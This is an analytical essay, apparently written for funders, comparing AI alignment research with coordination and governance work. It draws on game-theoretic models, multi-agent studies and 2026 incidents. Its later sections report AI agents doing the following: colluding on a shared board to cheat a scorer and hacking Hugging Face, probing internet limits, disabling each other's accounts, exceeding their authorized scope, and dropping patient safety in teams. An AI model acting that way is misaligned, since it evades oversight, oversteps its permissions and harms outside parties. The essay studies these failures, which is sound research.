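The generous agents are less aligned with their owners. On the scale that Sourbut and colleagues use in their simulations, an agent with a weight of 2/3 scores about 0.64 for individual alignment, yet its owner gets three times as much as the owner of a perfectly aligned agent. More alignment helps on average in the simulations, but in this case it leaves the owner worse off.

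But neither company would choose a generous agent on its own. If one company uses a generous agent and the other a loyal one, the first gets 0 and the second gets 5, so the choice of agent is the same dilemma again. Sourbut and colleagues leave out how principals respond to each other's choice of agent, which decides the outcome here. An agreement that binds only if both sign avoids this problem, because a company whose agent can sign it still gets 1 if the rival refuses, the same as before. A donor who wanted companies to adopt research results voluntarily would therefore have a reason to prefer work on enforceable agreements to work on generous agents.

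The example proves that loyalty and competence aren't always enough, but not that AI developers are in this position. If racing also endangered the racer, the payoff from racing against a rival that holds back might be 2 instead of 5. A loyal agent would then hold back as long as it expected the rival to do the same, and the remaining problem would be trust. Shulman's honest advisers would have roughly this effect by showing leaders that winning the race is worth less than they thought. The companies in the example also meet only once, whereas real rivals meet repeatedly and can punish each other for cheating.

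Sourbut and colleagues remark that in a true prisoner's dilemma the only option is to race, and that agents with better cooperative abilities wouldn't face one. Someone who expects very capable agents to invent enforceable agreements by themselves can accept the whole model and still think alignment is enough in practice.

### What "insufficient" leaves out

Suppose both companies get 2.9 when both race, with every other payoff unchanged. Loyal agents still race, so alignment is still insufficient, but each company now loses only 0.1, one-twentieth of its loss in the first version. The budget question depends on the size of this loss, *B* − *E* in the formula, and on the cost of preventing it.

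Coordination is also necessary but not sufficient. Two disloyal agents that cooperate perfectly will get the best result for themselves, and their owners may get nothing. The slogan is therefore no reason to prioritize one over the other. In the two-step model from an earlier section, neither step is sufficient whatever numbers are used, but which step is the better investment depends on the assumed costs.

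If alignment is necessary but not sufficient, and whatever else is needed won't happen by itself, then somebody has to work on the rest. This rules out the world putting all its effort into alignment for the whole period. But a single foundation or graduate deciding what to work on also has to consider what everyone else is already doing.

### Kosoy's three outcomes

In a comment on Critch's 2020 post, Vanessa Kosoy discussed which work should come first by dividing AI progress into three dimensions: capability (what AI systems can do), atomic alignment (Kosoy's term for single-system alignment), and social alignment (the ability to align all AI systems together with society as a whole).

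The outcome depends on whether atomic and social alignment keep up with AI capability. In outcome A, atomic alignment falls behind, very powerful AI serves no user, and the future contains almost nothing that people value. In outcome B, atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment doesn't. A small part of the population then uses powerful AI to gain absolute power and creates an extremely unequal world, perhaps after wars between factions. In outcome C, both keep up, and AI benefits everyone. Kosoy thought C was better than B and B arguably better than A, but allowed that some versions of B could be worse than A.

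This ranking doesn't determine what to work on first. If companies will solve atomic alignment in time anyway, extra effort should go to social alignment. It should go to atomic alignment if that is hard and social alignment becomes easy afterwards, or if nobody can make progress on social alignment until atomic alignment reaches some milestone. Also, the more tolerable outcome B is for people outside the elite, the more important it is to avoid outcome A. Kosoy was less convinced than Critch that social alignment should be the main focus, and asked for more detailed arguments on these points.

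Christiano asked what outcome B had to do with the research Critch was recommending, and why a group that gained power through uneven AI progress would use methods that shared it. Kosoy replied that the answer depends on how much more AI power a larger budget buys. If money and a technical lead give overwhelming superiority, one system may dominate, and it would have to be democratic by design or have very secure controls on who can use it. If a larger budget buys little extra power, ordinary people's AIs might together match those of companies and governments, and the main need would be AIs that coordinate well. In between, Kosoy expected the free market to lead to outcome B, with regulation arguably the only way to avoid it. Only the second case clearly calls for multi-agent research, and the third calls for governance.

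Kosoy added that if atomic alignment is flawed, it might be better for AI systems to be bad at coordinating. The delegation model supports this, since disloyal agents that learn to cooperate become better at getting what they want at their owners' expense. This is a reason to put atomic alignment ahead of research that makes agents cooperate, or at least to advance the two together. Another commenter thought that some collective tools need atomic alignment first, such as an AI that helps two people draft a contract within limits set by a third. Both arguments affect the order of technical research much more than the case for funding governance, because neither applies to a treaty or law that people negotiate themselves.

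### Alignment as a problem of governance

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment itself is primarily a problem of governance, which goes further than saying that alignment is necessary but not sufficient. LaCroix uses "structural" to refer to the relation between people who delegate tasks and the systems that carry them out, whether or not anyone is competing. The paper starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, which arises when, for example, shareholders rely on managers who have different aims or know more than they do.

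Misalignment can arise in three ways. The system's formal objective may be a poor substitute for the real goal. People may lack the information to check what the system is doing. And the people it affects may want different things. LaCroix's example is software meant to reduce crime by predicting where it will happen. The software learns from arrest records, which mostly show where the police have been. It sends more officers to neighborhoods that already had many, they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The residents are harmed and have the least power to correct it. Even a transparent system with a well-chosen objective could benefit one group by harming another.

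LaCroix concludes that design alone cannot solve alignment and that institutions have to manage it continually. Regulators and liability rules can restrict the objectives that companies pursue, audits and incident reports can spread information, and public consultation can widen the group whose interests count. He expects the problem to get harder as systems become more general and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, was easier to align because it had one narrow, well-defined task.

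LaCroix considers a proposal from Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling that people who disagree about values might still agree on a fair procedure for deciding what a system should do. A system that followed the result could then count as aligned. LaCroix answers that a fair procedure can still produce a badly specified objective or leave people unable to inspect the system, and that powerful and expert participants will have more influence over any real procedure. This answer is convincing, but it also implies limits on what governance can do. An auditor needs tools for seeing inside a model, and a regulator who sets a good objective needs engineers who can make a system follow it. LaCroix says his account complements technical work, so it gives a donor no reason to move money between technical work and governance.

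LaCroix argues that the more people one includes, the less their preferences have in common, until the set of shared human values is effectively empty or too vague to guide a machine. This is a serious problem for a system that allocates police or moderates speech, but preventing extinction requires much less agreement, because almost everyone wants to survive.

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures misalignment separately for each issue, as the chance that two randomly chosen members of a population, human or AI, have incompatible goals. If 100 people split evenly between two incompatible tax policies, the score is about 0.51. If 99 of them want humanity to survive and one doesn't, it is 0.02. Because the same group can be divided on one issue and nearly united on another, disagreement about fairness or taxation doesn't show that aligning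 AI with human survival is hopeless.

However, the basic measure gives every person the same weight, so a score of 0.02 may greatly understate the harm one person with a very capable AI could do. Better alignment of individual AI systems wouldn't stop the minority that Critch expects to accept a machine economy, so protection would have to come from laws, other people's AI systems, or limits on who can use the most capable AI.

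## Whether progress in alignment eases or sharpens competition

Laws and agreements that would protect people from such a minority take years to write, and progress on alignment may change how much time there is to write them. The two-step model left open the sign of *c′*, which is whether that progress would help or hinder coordination. The answer depends in large part on how companies respond when safety becomes easier.

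### Shipping when ready

Critch and Christiano debated this question in the comments on Critch's 2020 post, starting from the score of 1 out of 10 that Critch had given robustness research. Critch argued that companies release a product as soon as it is reliable enough, so better research leads to earlier releases of products that are about as reliable as before. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. For example, a company might release a product once its reliability and speed add up to some total. Better reliability research would then lead that company to release a more reliable but somewhat slower product.

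Suppose a product scores 60 for reliability and 40 for speed, and each month of work adds 2 points of reliability and 3 of speed. Critch's company ships when reliability reaches 80, which takes 10 months. Christiano's company ships when the two scores add up to 150, which also takes 10 months, with reliability at 80 and speed at 70. Now suppose research doubles the monthly gain in reliability to 4 points. Critch's company ships after 5 months, still with a reliability of 80. Christiano's company ships after about 7 months, with reliability at 89 and speed at 61.

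The company in Christiano's example ships a safer product, but almost three months earlier, so even on his account the research leaves less time for the treaty negotiations Critch wanted. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real release decisions that he treated it as the only factor. Neither offered data. Critch still recommended robustness research to people who wanted to learn about safety, and he didn't conclude that it was harmful.

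*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is closer to Christiano's view. It describes a reasonable but hurried developer who will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. More efficient methods then provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness. Redwood adds that capability research can raise the developer's limit if each gain in usefulness matters less to the developer than the last. It also warns that the model suits only some decisions. In others, lost usefulness may be only a minor factor in whether a safety measure is politically feasible.

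In a 2020 report, Critch and Krueger sorted 29 research directions by how many people and how many AI systems each involves. They warned that an early release might be dangerous because solving the problems of one person with one system could speed powerful AI into a world of many owners and many systems before anyone had prepared for it. The shift from one system to many may be quick, because whoever has a useful system has a strong reason to copy it, and other people soon want a say in what it does. Success with a single system could also make people falsely confident about groups of systems.

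This warning applies only to faults that delay a release. Customers won't buy a household robot that breaks dishes, so its maker has to fix the fault before selling it, and research on the fault mostly brings the sale forward. A fault that appears once in a million hours, or only when nobody is watching, may not delay the sale, so research on it mostly changes the product rather than its release date. A funder who accepts Critch's view of release dates could therefore still support alignment work on failures that ordinary testing and customer complaints would miss.

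### Spending a safety gain on performance

A company can also keep its release date and use a safety improvement to build a more powerful system. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* compares this form of risk compensation to people taking more risks when they wear seatbelts or bicycle helmets. Their extra risk-taking usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. Companies in a race have another reason to take the risk, since a rival may take it first, so competition can cancel all of the benefit.

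The web app lets users explore the safety-performance tradeoff model, which Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out in a 2022 working paper. In the model, each company picks a point on a curve along which more capable systems are less safe. Higher performance improves the company's chance of beating its rivals. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, and the company can use the gain for more safety, more performance or some of both.

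Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, write out the equations for a closely related model. Each company buys computing power and divides it between safety (*Xₛ*) and performance (*Xₚ*):

*p* = *B* × *Xₚ*^*β*

*s* = *A* × *Xₛ*^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

Here *p* is performance and *s* is the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and *α* and *β* measure how strongly each responds to more computing power. The last parameter, *θ*, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A company's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. If *σ* is the chance that no company causes a disaster, company *i* expects

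*uᵢ* = *σ* × (*pᵢ* / total *p*) − (1 − *σ*) × *d* − the cost of its computing power.

Winning is worth 1, and *d* is what the company loses in a disaster.

An alignment breakthrough can leave the risk of disaster unchanged, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. In the example, two identical companies have fixed safety budgets, the cost of performance is ignored, *θ* is 1, and a disaster is twice as bad for each company as winning is good (*d* = 2). The odds of avoiding a disaster are then *A*/*p*. In equilibrium, each company's chance of causing a disaster is 0.25 / [*θ* × (0.5 + *d*)], or 10 percent. This doesn't depend on *A*, so if a breakthrough doubles *A*, each company doubles its performance and its chance of causing a disaster stays at 10 percent.

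| Situation | Performance of each company | Chance that each causes a disaster | Chance of any disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough (*A* = 90) | 10 | 10% | 19% |
| *A* doubles, performance stays the same | 10 | 5.3% | 10.2% |
| *A* doubles, companies respond freely | 20 | 10% | 19% |
| *A* doubles, performance can't exceed 15 | 15 | 7.7% | 14.8% |
| *A* doubles again, same limit | 15 | 4% | 7.8% |

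After the breakthrough, both companies would prefer to stay at a performance of 10, where each has an expected payoff of 0.244. But if only one raised its performance to about 17, its expected payoff would be 0.276. Because both have this incentive, they end up at 20, where each has an expected payoff of 0.025, the same as before the breakthrough. The companies need an agreement to keep the benefit of the research. Customers get a more capable product, but the model leaves out the value of that.

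The limit of 15 in the table is what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is too expensive to be practical. The first 50 percent improvement in *A* only brings the companies to the boundary, and any further improvement lowers the risk. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd but reasonable conclusion that safety research may help most when companies are careless, because they are already at the boundary. A small improvement may only make moderately careful companies bolder.

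The effect also depends on whether a safety method keeps working on stronger systems. Suppose a method doubles the odds of safety for systems with performance up to 10 and does nothing above that. In the worked case, both companies stay at 10 and the chance of disaster falls to 10.2 percent, so they keep the whole safety gain. Researchers usually regard it as a weakness if a method stops working on stronger systems, but here it removes the temptation to build them. Modeling Cooperation also lists insights that don't scale with performance among the exceptions to risk compensation. The other two exceptions are improving only the leader's safety and, if the leader is already at the boundary, improving the laggard's. Both can reduce risk, though neither always does.

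An improvement that helps the strongest systems most can sharpen competition enough to raise total risk. If research lowers *θ* from 1 to 0.8 and performance stays at 10, each company's risk falls from 10 to 6.6 percent. But if the companies respond freely, they raise performance to about 24. Each company's risk then rises to 12.5 percent, and the chance of any disaster is 23 percent, up from 19 percent before the improvement. Modeling Cooperation reports that its own model can also show total risk rising, but thinks this highly unlikely in practice because the improvement would have to extend to every level of performance and one particular formula would have to determine the winner of the contest.

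### The price of computing power

Alignment progress can also change which policies work. Jensen and colleagues found that, when companies are identical, raising the price of computing power makes disaster less likely only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. This is because multiplying both of a company's budgets by some factor multiplies its odds of safety by that factor raised to the power *α* − *θβ*. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, quadrupling computing power halves the odds of safety when *θ* is 2 and raises them by about 41 percent when *θ* is 0.5.

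A tax on AI chips would therefore reduce risk while safety is very expensive for powerful systems, but could increase it once alignment research had made safety cheap enough. Within this model, someone who campaigns for expensive chips to reduce risk is assuming that research hasn't yet reached that point.

The effect of subsidizing a single company depends on the size of the subsidy and on which company receives it. A very large subsidy can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored company is free to be careful. A smaller one often increases the risk. Subsidizing a company that considers safety much harder than its rivals do usually reduces the risk if only the winner can cause a disaster, but subsidizing one that considers it only somewhat harder often increases it. If the companies differ instead in how much they would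 lose in a disaster, it is often better to subsidize the one that would lose less and is therefore less careful. That company is under less pressure to cut corners when it leads, but cuts many when it has to catch up.

Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of parameters, and they describe the results as robust observations, not proofs. The result about very large subsidies assumes that companies want only to win. A company that valued more powerful AI for its own sake would keep pushing after its rivals had given up. The model also leaves out the danger of putting one company so far ahead that its rivals stop competing, which matters a lot to anyone worried about concentrated power.

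### Danger as a reason for restraint

The companies in those models choose once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed continuously and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A disaster that ruins both companies can happen only while the more advanced system is above the threshold. If both companies keep to the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they face no risk.

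In the version where the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant *λ*, let *m* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and *k* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*) × (*m* − *k*), the companies can't sustain permanent pacing. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*) × *m*, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't. Between these two values, either pacing or racing can happen.

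Suppose *m* is 2, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 0.3. If safety advances at half the companies' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the companies race. If it advances at nine tenths of their top speed, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing can last. Faster alignment research makes restraint possible here because a company gives up less by waiting for safety to catch up.

But suppose research then makes going beyond the threshold less deadly, so that *λ* falls from 0.3 to 0.05 while safety still advances at nine tenths of top speed. This *λ* is below the lower cutoff, so the companies race, and their disaster rate rises from zero under pacing to 5 percent per unit of time. Real alignment research probably both speeds up the threshold and lowers *λ*. Training methods that keep up with each new generation of models resemble a faster threshold, while a way of containing the damage from a model that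 nobody understands resembles a lower *λ*.

The same kind of reversal appears in the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), if each of two developers either always plays safe or always plays unsafe. Two safe developers get 59 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 121.6, but loses everything with some probability. If that probability is 60 percent, playing unsafe against a safe developer yields 48.6 on average, so both stay safe. If safety research cuts the probability to 40 percent, that average rises to 73 and both play unsafe. Each then expects 40.8, less than the 59 from playing safe, because the unsafe developers also compete with each other. The probability would have to fall below about 13 percent for two unsafe developers to do better than two safe ones. The risk in this game falls on the developer who takes it,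 so the payoffs leave out the harm to everyone else.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) gives a less alarming estimate of how much of a safety gain companies would offset. In its model, three laboratories divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Forcing each laboratory to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, even though the laboratories respond by raising their capability share from 50 to 75 percent. They can't raise it further because the two kinds of research then use all their computing power. This limit is a performance boundary, and the safety gain survives for the reason Modeling Cooperation gives.

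With the same 25 percent safety share, a common limit on the speed of research lowers the figure to 4.1 percent. The starting figure of 75 percent is an illustrative assumption, and Gan's model probably exaggerates how far laboratories would go, because it assumes they place no value on serving customers. On these numbers, safety work helps substantially but does much less than an agreement about speed. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

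### Obedient systems with many owners

If alignment to individual users succeeds completely, every government, company or armed group that can obtain a powerful system will have one that follows its orders, including orders to act against the others. Critch, whose case for social choice theory starts from this situation, doubted that it would make society better able to survive. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the beginning, with workings that outsiders can inspect and effects they can recognize as fair. Otherwise, he expected people to fight over what each other's systems were doing.

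The total risk depends heavily on the number of owners. If five owners each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and the chances are independent, the total risk is about 5 percent. With a hundred such owners, it is about 63 percent.

The best reply is that owners get these systems through progress in capability, not alignment, and that the same hundred owners would be in more danger if their systems were disobedient. Christiano added that aligned systems could help people negotiate and draft agreements, and that existing institutions would have aligned systems too. Developers also need alignment methods to make a system reliably refuse harmful requests, so the research that makes a system obedient can also limit its obedience. Those limits last only while somebody responsible controls the system, because an owner who can retrain it can often remove them.

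The reply is weaker if distrust is what keeps dangerous owners from using AI. A dictator who can't be sure that an automated army will obey may not build one. Suppose fifty owners would use a system they didn't fully trust, and each has a 1 percent chance of deliberately causing a catastrophe and a 2 percent chance of causing one by losing control of the system. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 78 percent. If alignment eliminates the risk of losing control but leads another fifty owners to use the system, the chance falls to 63 percent. The number of owners would have to triple for the chance to return to about 78 percent.

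With these invented numbers, the argument from many owners shows that a great deal of danger remains, but not that alignment is harmful. It counts against alignment work only if losing control is already unlikely compared with deliberate misuse, or if many more people are waiting for a system they can trust. Limiting who may have the most capable systems would help in either case.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

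In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its authorized scope during internal tests, which is an alignment failure in the ordinary sense. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models that month, and the Associated Press reported in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites..." that the company would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards. OpenAI had not released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public by October 7.

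The case fits both Critch's account and Christiano's. The model fell short of some standard and OpenAI held it back, so a method that kept it within its scope would presumably have put it on sale in October, as Critch's account suggests. But Christiano's company would also hold back a product that was unreliable enough, however capable it was. The accounts differ about the version that OpenAI eventually releases. Critch would expect it to be only about as reliable as the standard requires, while Christiano would expect better alignment methods to make it more reliable than that. A company that has recently had to explain a security failure may also be stricter than usual, and a company that shelves a public release can still use the model internally. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when rivals can't see each other's internal models, because a company that breaks an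 understanding can build a larger lead before anyone notices.

Older cases give mixed evidence. Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake to make the car's ride look better. They were trading safety against another quality, as Christiano's account would suggest, but this made the car they put on the road more dangerous. In 2025, OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o and withdrew it after complaints. If the company had a reliability standard, that standard evidently didn't catch the fault before the release.

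Better evidence would come from giving every major model the same tests at release, with an outside body keeping the questions secret so that companies couldn't train for them. Researchers would also need to know when each model finished training, how capable it was, and how recently a rival had released something. If Critch is right, better alignment methods will shorten the wait before release and leave scores about the same, whereas if Christiano is right, scores will rise. If competition lowers standards, scores will drop when a rival has just launched.

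Scores alone would miss some risk compensation, because customers can also respond to a more reliable system by giving it more to do. If the failure rate per task falls to a tenth but people give the system twenty times as many unsupervised tasks, the number of failures doubles. Researchers would therefore need to know how much unsupervised work each model does. Companies can measure this but mostly keep it private. OpenAI could provide one useful data point by publishing its next released model's scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, along with the permissions it gives that model.

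## Whether well-behaved systems make well-behaved groups

Companies mostly test a new model alone on a single task, but after release it increasingly works alongside other agents, some with the same owner and some with rival owners. If safe behavior in single agents carries over to groups, ordinary alignment work already covers much of what multi-agent research would study, and a funder can spend little on that research. If it doesn't carry over, a good test score is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use, and somebody has to study groups separately.

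### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of what can go wrong. The Cooperative AI Foundation published it, and many of its contributors work on the subject, so they have some stake in the subject's importance.

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to work together. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two self-driving cars with the same owner each wait for the other to go first. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate and fight or waste resources. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete or to check each other. Collusion could undermine amplified oversight, because two copies of a model could overlook each other's mistakes instead of pointing them out to the human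 judge.

The survey also describes seven conditions that make these failures more likely.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Research that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, so they misunderstand or deceive each other | Working out what agents should reveal, and making them truthful |
| Network effects | One agent's error spreads, or many copies share one flaw | Monitoring and simulating whole networks |
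| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad habits | Testing agents against many kinds of partner and rival |
| Destabilizing dynamics | Systems that react to each other create feedback loops | Monitoring the loops and finding ways to damp them |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make promises too rigid to abandon | Institutions, human approval and limits on commitments |
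| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that no member has | Studying and monitoring the group as a unit |
| Multi-agent security | Many agents attack together, or one compromised agent infects others | Secure ways for agents to interact |

Hammond and colleagues list "Alignment is Not Enough" first among their implications for AI safety. They give several reasons for treating group risks as distinct from the risks of single systems. As in the delegation games, loyal agents can still fight when their principals' interests are opposed. Errors that are tolerable in one system can compound across a network. Groups can also develop dangerous abilities or goals that nobody could find by examining a single member. Experiments are needed to find out how often errors compound or new goals appear.

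*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, by Rakshit Trivedi and four co-authors, explains why ordinary tests might miss such failures. A fixed test stays the same however a system behaves, but people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to the system once it is in use. In the paper's hypothetical example, three rival reservation services in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' software responds by overbooking, and pricing software reacts to the apparent demand. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people have had no dinner, although every system has met its own objective.

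They use the term "train-test-deploy gap" for the difference between a system's performance on past data and its performance among others who react to it. They expect this gap to matter more as systems become more capable, because a system that exploits a pattern more effectively gives everyone else a stronger reason to change it. To address the gap, they propose testing systems against counterparts that adapt.

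The paper presents no experiments of its own. It criticizes AI development that treats other agents as part of the environment. That description is already partly out of date, since OpenAI trains its leading models to pass work to one another. But agents that share a task have little reason to exploit each other, so this training doesn't prepare them for rivals.

### The same model alone and in a team

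The most direct evidence comes from giving the same work to one agent and to a group of copies of it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues did this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), using twelve tasks in which business success conflicted with good behavior. Ten were consulting jobs, each based on a US federal agency's action against a company. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted a larger market share and higher profits, goals that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending.

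In the group version, agents played managers, specialists and interns, and emailed each other before one of them wrote the proposal. In the single version, one model simulated the whole discussion. Another model then scored each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7, using principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

The groups wrote better business proposals than single agents, but less ethical ones. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on average. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues compared only real proposals, the gap was 2.27 points, about 78 percent of the original. On a proposal for expanding a social media business, single agents scored 6.53 and groups 3.41. Human raters who scored 74 proposals without knowing which version had produced each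 one also found a gap, although their scores correlated only moderately with the model's (0.57).

When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Suppose each of three agents independently refuses a harmful request 30 percent of the time. If they work together and any willing agent can finish the job, they block the request only when all three refuse, which happens in under 3 percent of cases. If any one of them could veto the job, they would block it in about 66 percent. Copies of the same model will tend to refuse the same requests, so the real differences would be smaller. Still, a group can be much more or much less cautious than one of its agents alone, depending on how it handles refusals.

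In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons using one of the same software tasks. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

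No program could both catch 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the 100-patient test set and stay within the $1,000 budget. Catching 27 costs at least $1,445 per patient on average, and a $1,000 budget covers treatment for only 14 people. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents would sacrifice. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. In the basic team, a manager agent divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent.

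With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave problems to one another. Agents in teams were less likely to check the finished program for safety failures. When they did see harm, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as outside their job. Psychologists have described similar behavior in human bystanders since the 1960s. It is often good for an AI agent to keep to its assigned part, since an agent that freely rewrites other people's work can do damage, but in this case it meant that no agent took responsibility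 for the patients.

Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when told to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked well for three of the five models. Adding a safety document written by the manager made this approach reliable for all five.

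More capable models did worse in teams on this task, but Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear trend across all their tasks. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on another task, and a group chat partly helped the teams of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. These results give little support to the idea that greater capability will solve the problem or make it steadily worse.

Both experiments are limited evidence about groups in general. They share several researchers and the sepsis data, so neither independently confirms the other. Shen and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, but the main results come from Claude. The tasks force a choice between two instructions, and a team that lets patients die to meet its budget is still following one of them. Most people would judge the single agent's choice to be better, but the experiment alone can't establish that. Shen and colleagues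 claim only that in some realistic cases a model keeps to its developer's standards when alone and departs from them in a group.

How the gap can be closed matters to a funder as much as the gap itself. Srinivasan and colleagues fixed the team by reorganizing it, without retraining the model. A company that sells hospital software has good reason to do the same, because missing sepsis makes its product worse. But the catastrophes in the structural view mostly involve agents with different owners, such as rival companies, and nobody can appoint a safety lead over all of them.

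### Agents with different instructions

There is less evidence on agents whose aims conflict. *When AI Agents Clash* describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic put three Claude agents into the same software project with incompatible instructions and didn't tell them about each other. The agents treated changes that interfered with their work as deliberate obstruction, and escalated until they were disabling each other's accounts. *Notes on Patterns and Problems in Emerging Multiagent*, a reader's summary of the same study, concludes that small tendencies in individual agents can snowball in a group. Because the researchers built the conflict into the experiment, it doesn't show how often agents would face one in ordinary use.

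Agents can also harm people by cooperating too well. Trivedi et al. cite earlier work in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Suppose two shops buy an item for $10 and each sells it to 50 customers. If competition pushes the price down to $11, each shop earns $50. If both shops' programs learn to hold the price at $15, each shop earns $250 and the customers pay $400 more in total.

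Each program has served its owner and cooperated with the other perfectly. There would be no loss here under the delegation-games model, because the customers aren't principals in it. A researcher who tested either program alone, against a competitor with a fixed price, might never see the problem.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a much larger group formed by accident. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with some of its usual safeguards disabled to see the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a technical report by OpenAI describe what happened. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent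 six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

Some of the tasks had no solution, which OpenAI had not intended. Agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software service. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of those seem to have been looking for information about the automated scorer so they could trick it into passing them.

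Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. They held the answers back because they thought the scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. According to METR, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. One agent passed on the mistaken assumption in its notes to a successor, which then coordinated hundreds of others in search of a way around the nonexistent check.

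Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some raised ethical doubts. METR found one that declined to take part, and another that avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but otherwise continued. Of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in.

### One fault in many copies

The attack could be a product of the group, or it could come from one fault that OpenAI's training had put into every copy of the model. The evidence for such a fault is good. OpenAI found that during training its models had increasingly learned to cheat on tasks, probe the systems around them and use improvised channels to communicate. Training had rewarded this behavior in some cases. In May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task had tried by itself to get around the limits on its internet access, before it could get encouragement from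 any message board.

The share of agents that joined the attack also overstates the group's influence. The board attracted agents that were already struggling. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to take part. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the board, so the 90 percent applies to a largely self-selected group.

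But the fault alone doesn't explain the scale. Suppose each of 700 agents, working alone, had a 1 in 500 chance of finding a way into another company's systems. On average 1.4 of them would succeed, with a 75 percent chance that at least one did. The rest would stay outside, but if the agents shared a message board, the first success would let everyone in. The agents did share credentials and techniques this way, and they divided the later work between them. Some also gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others, occasionally after other agents had pressed them to.

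It is less certain whether the group could do things a single agent couldn't. METR thinks even very long-running agents probably couldn't have reached some of the same milestones alone. It adds that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and that some of their coordination may have distracted them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* treats the message board as a clear gain in ability, because agents used discoveries others had shared.

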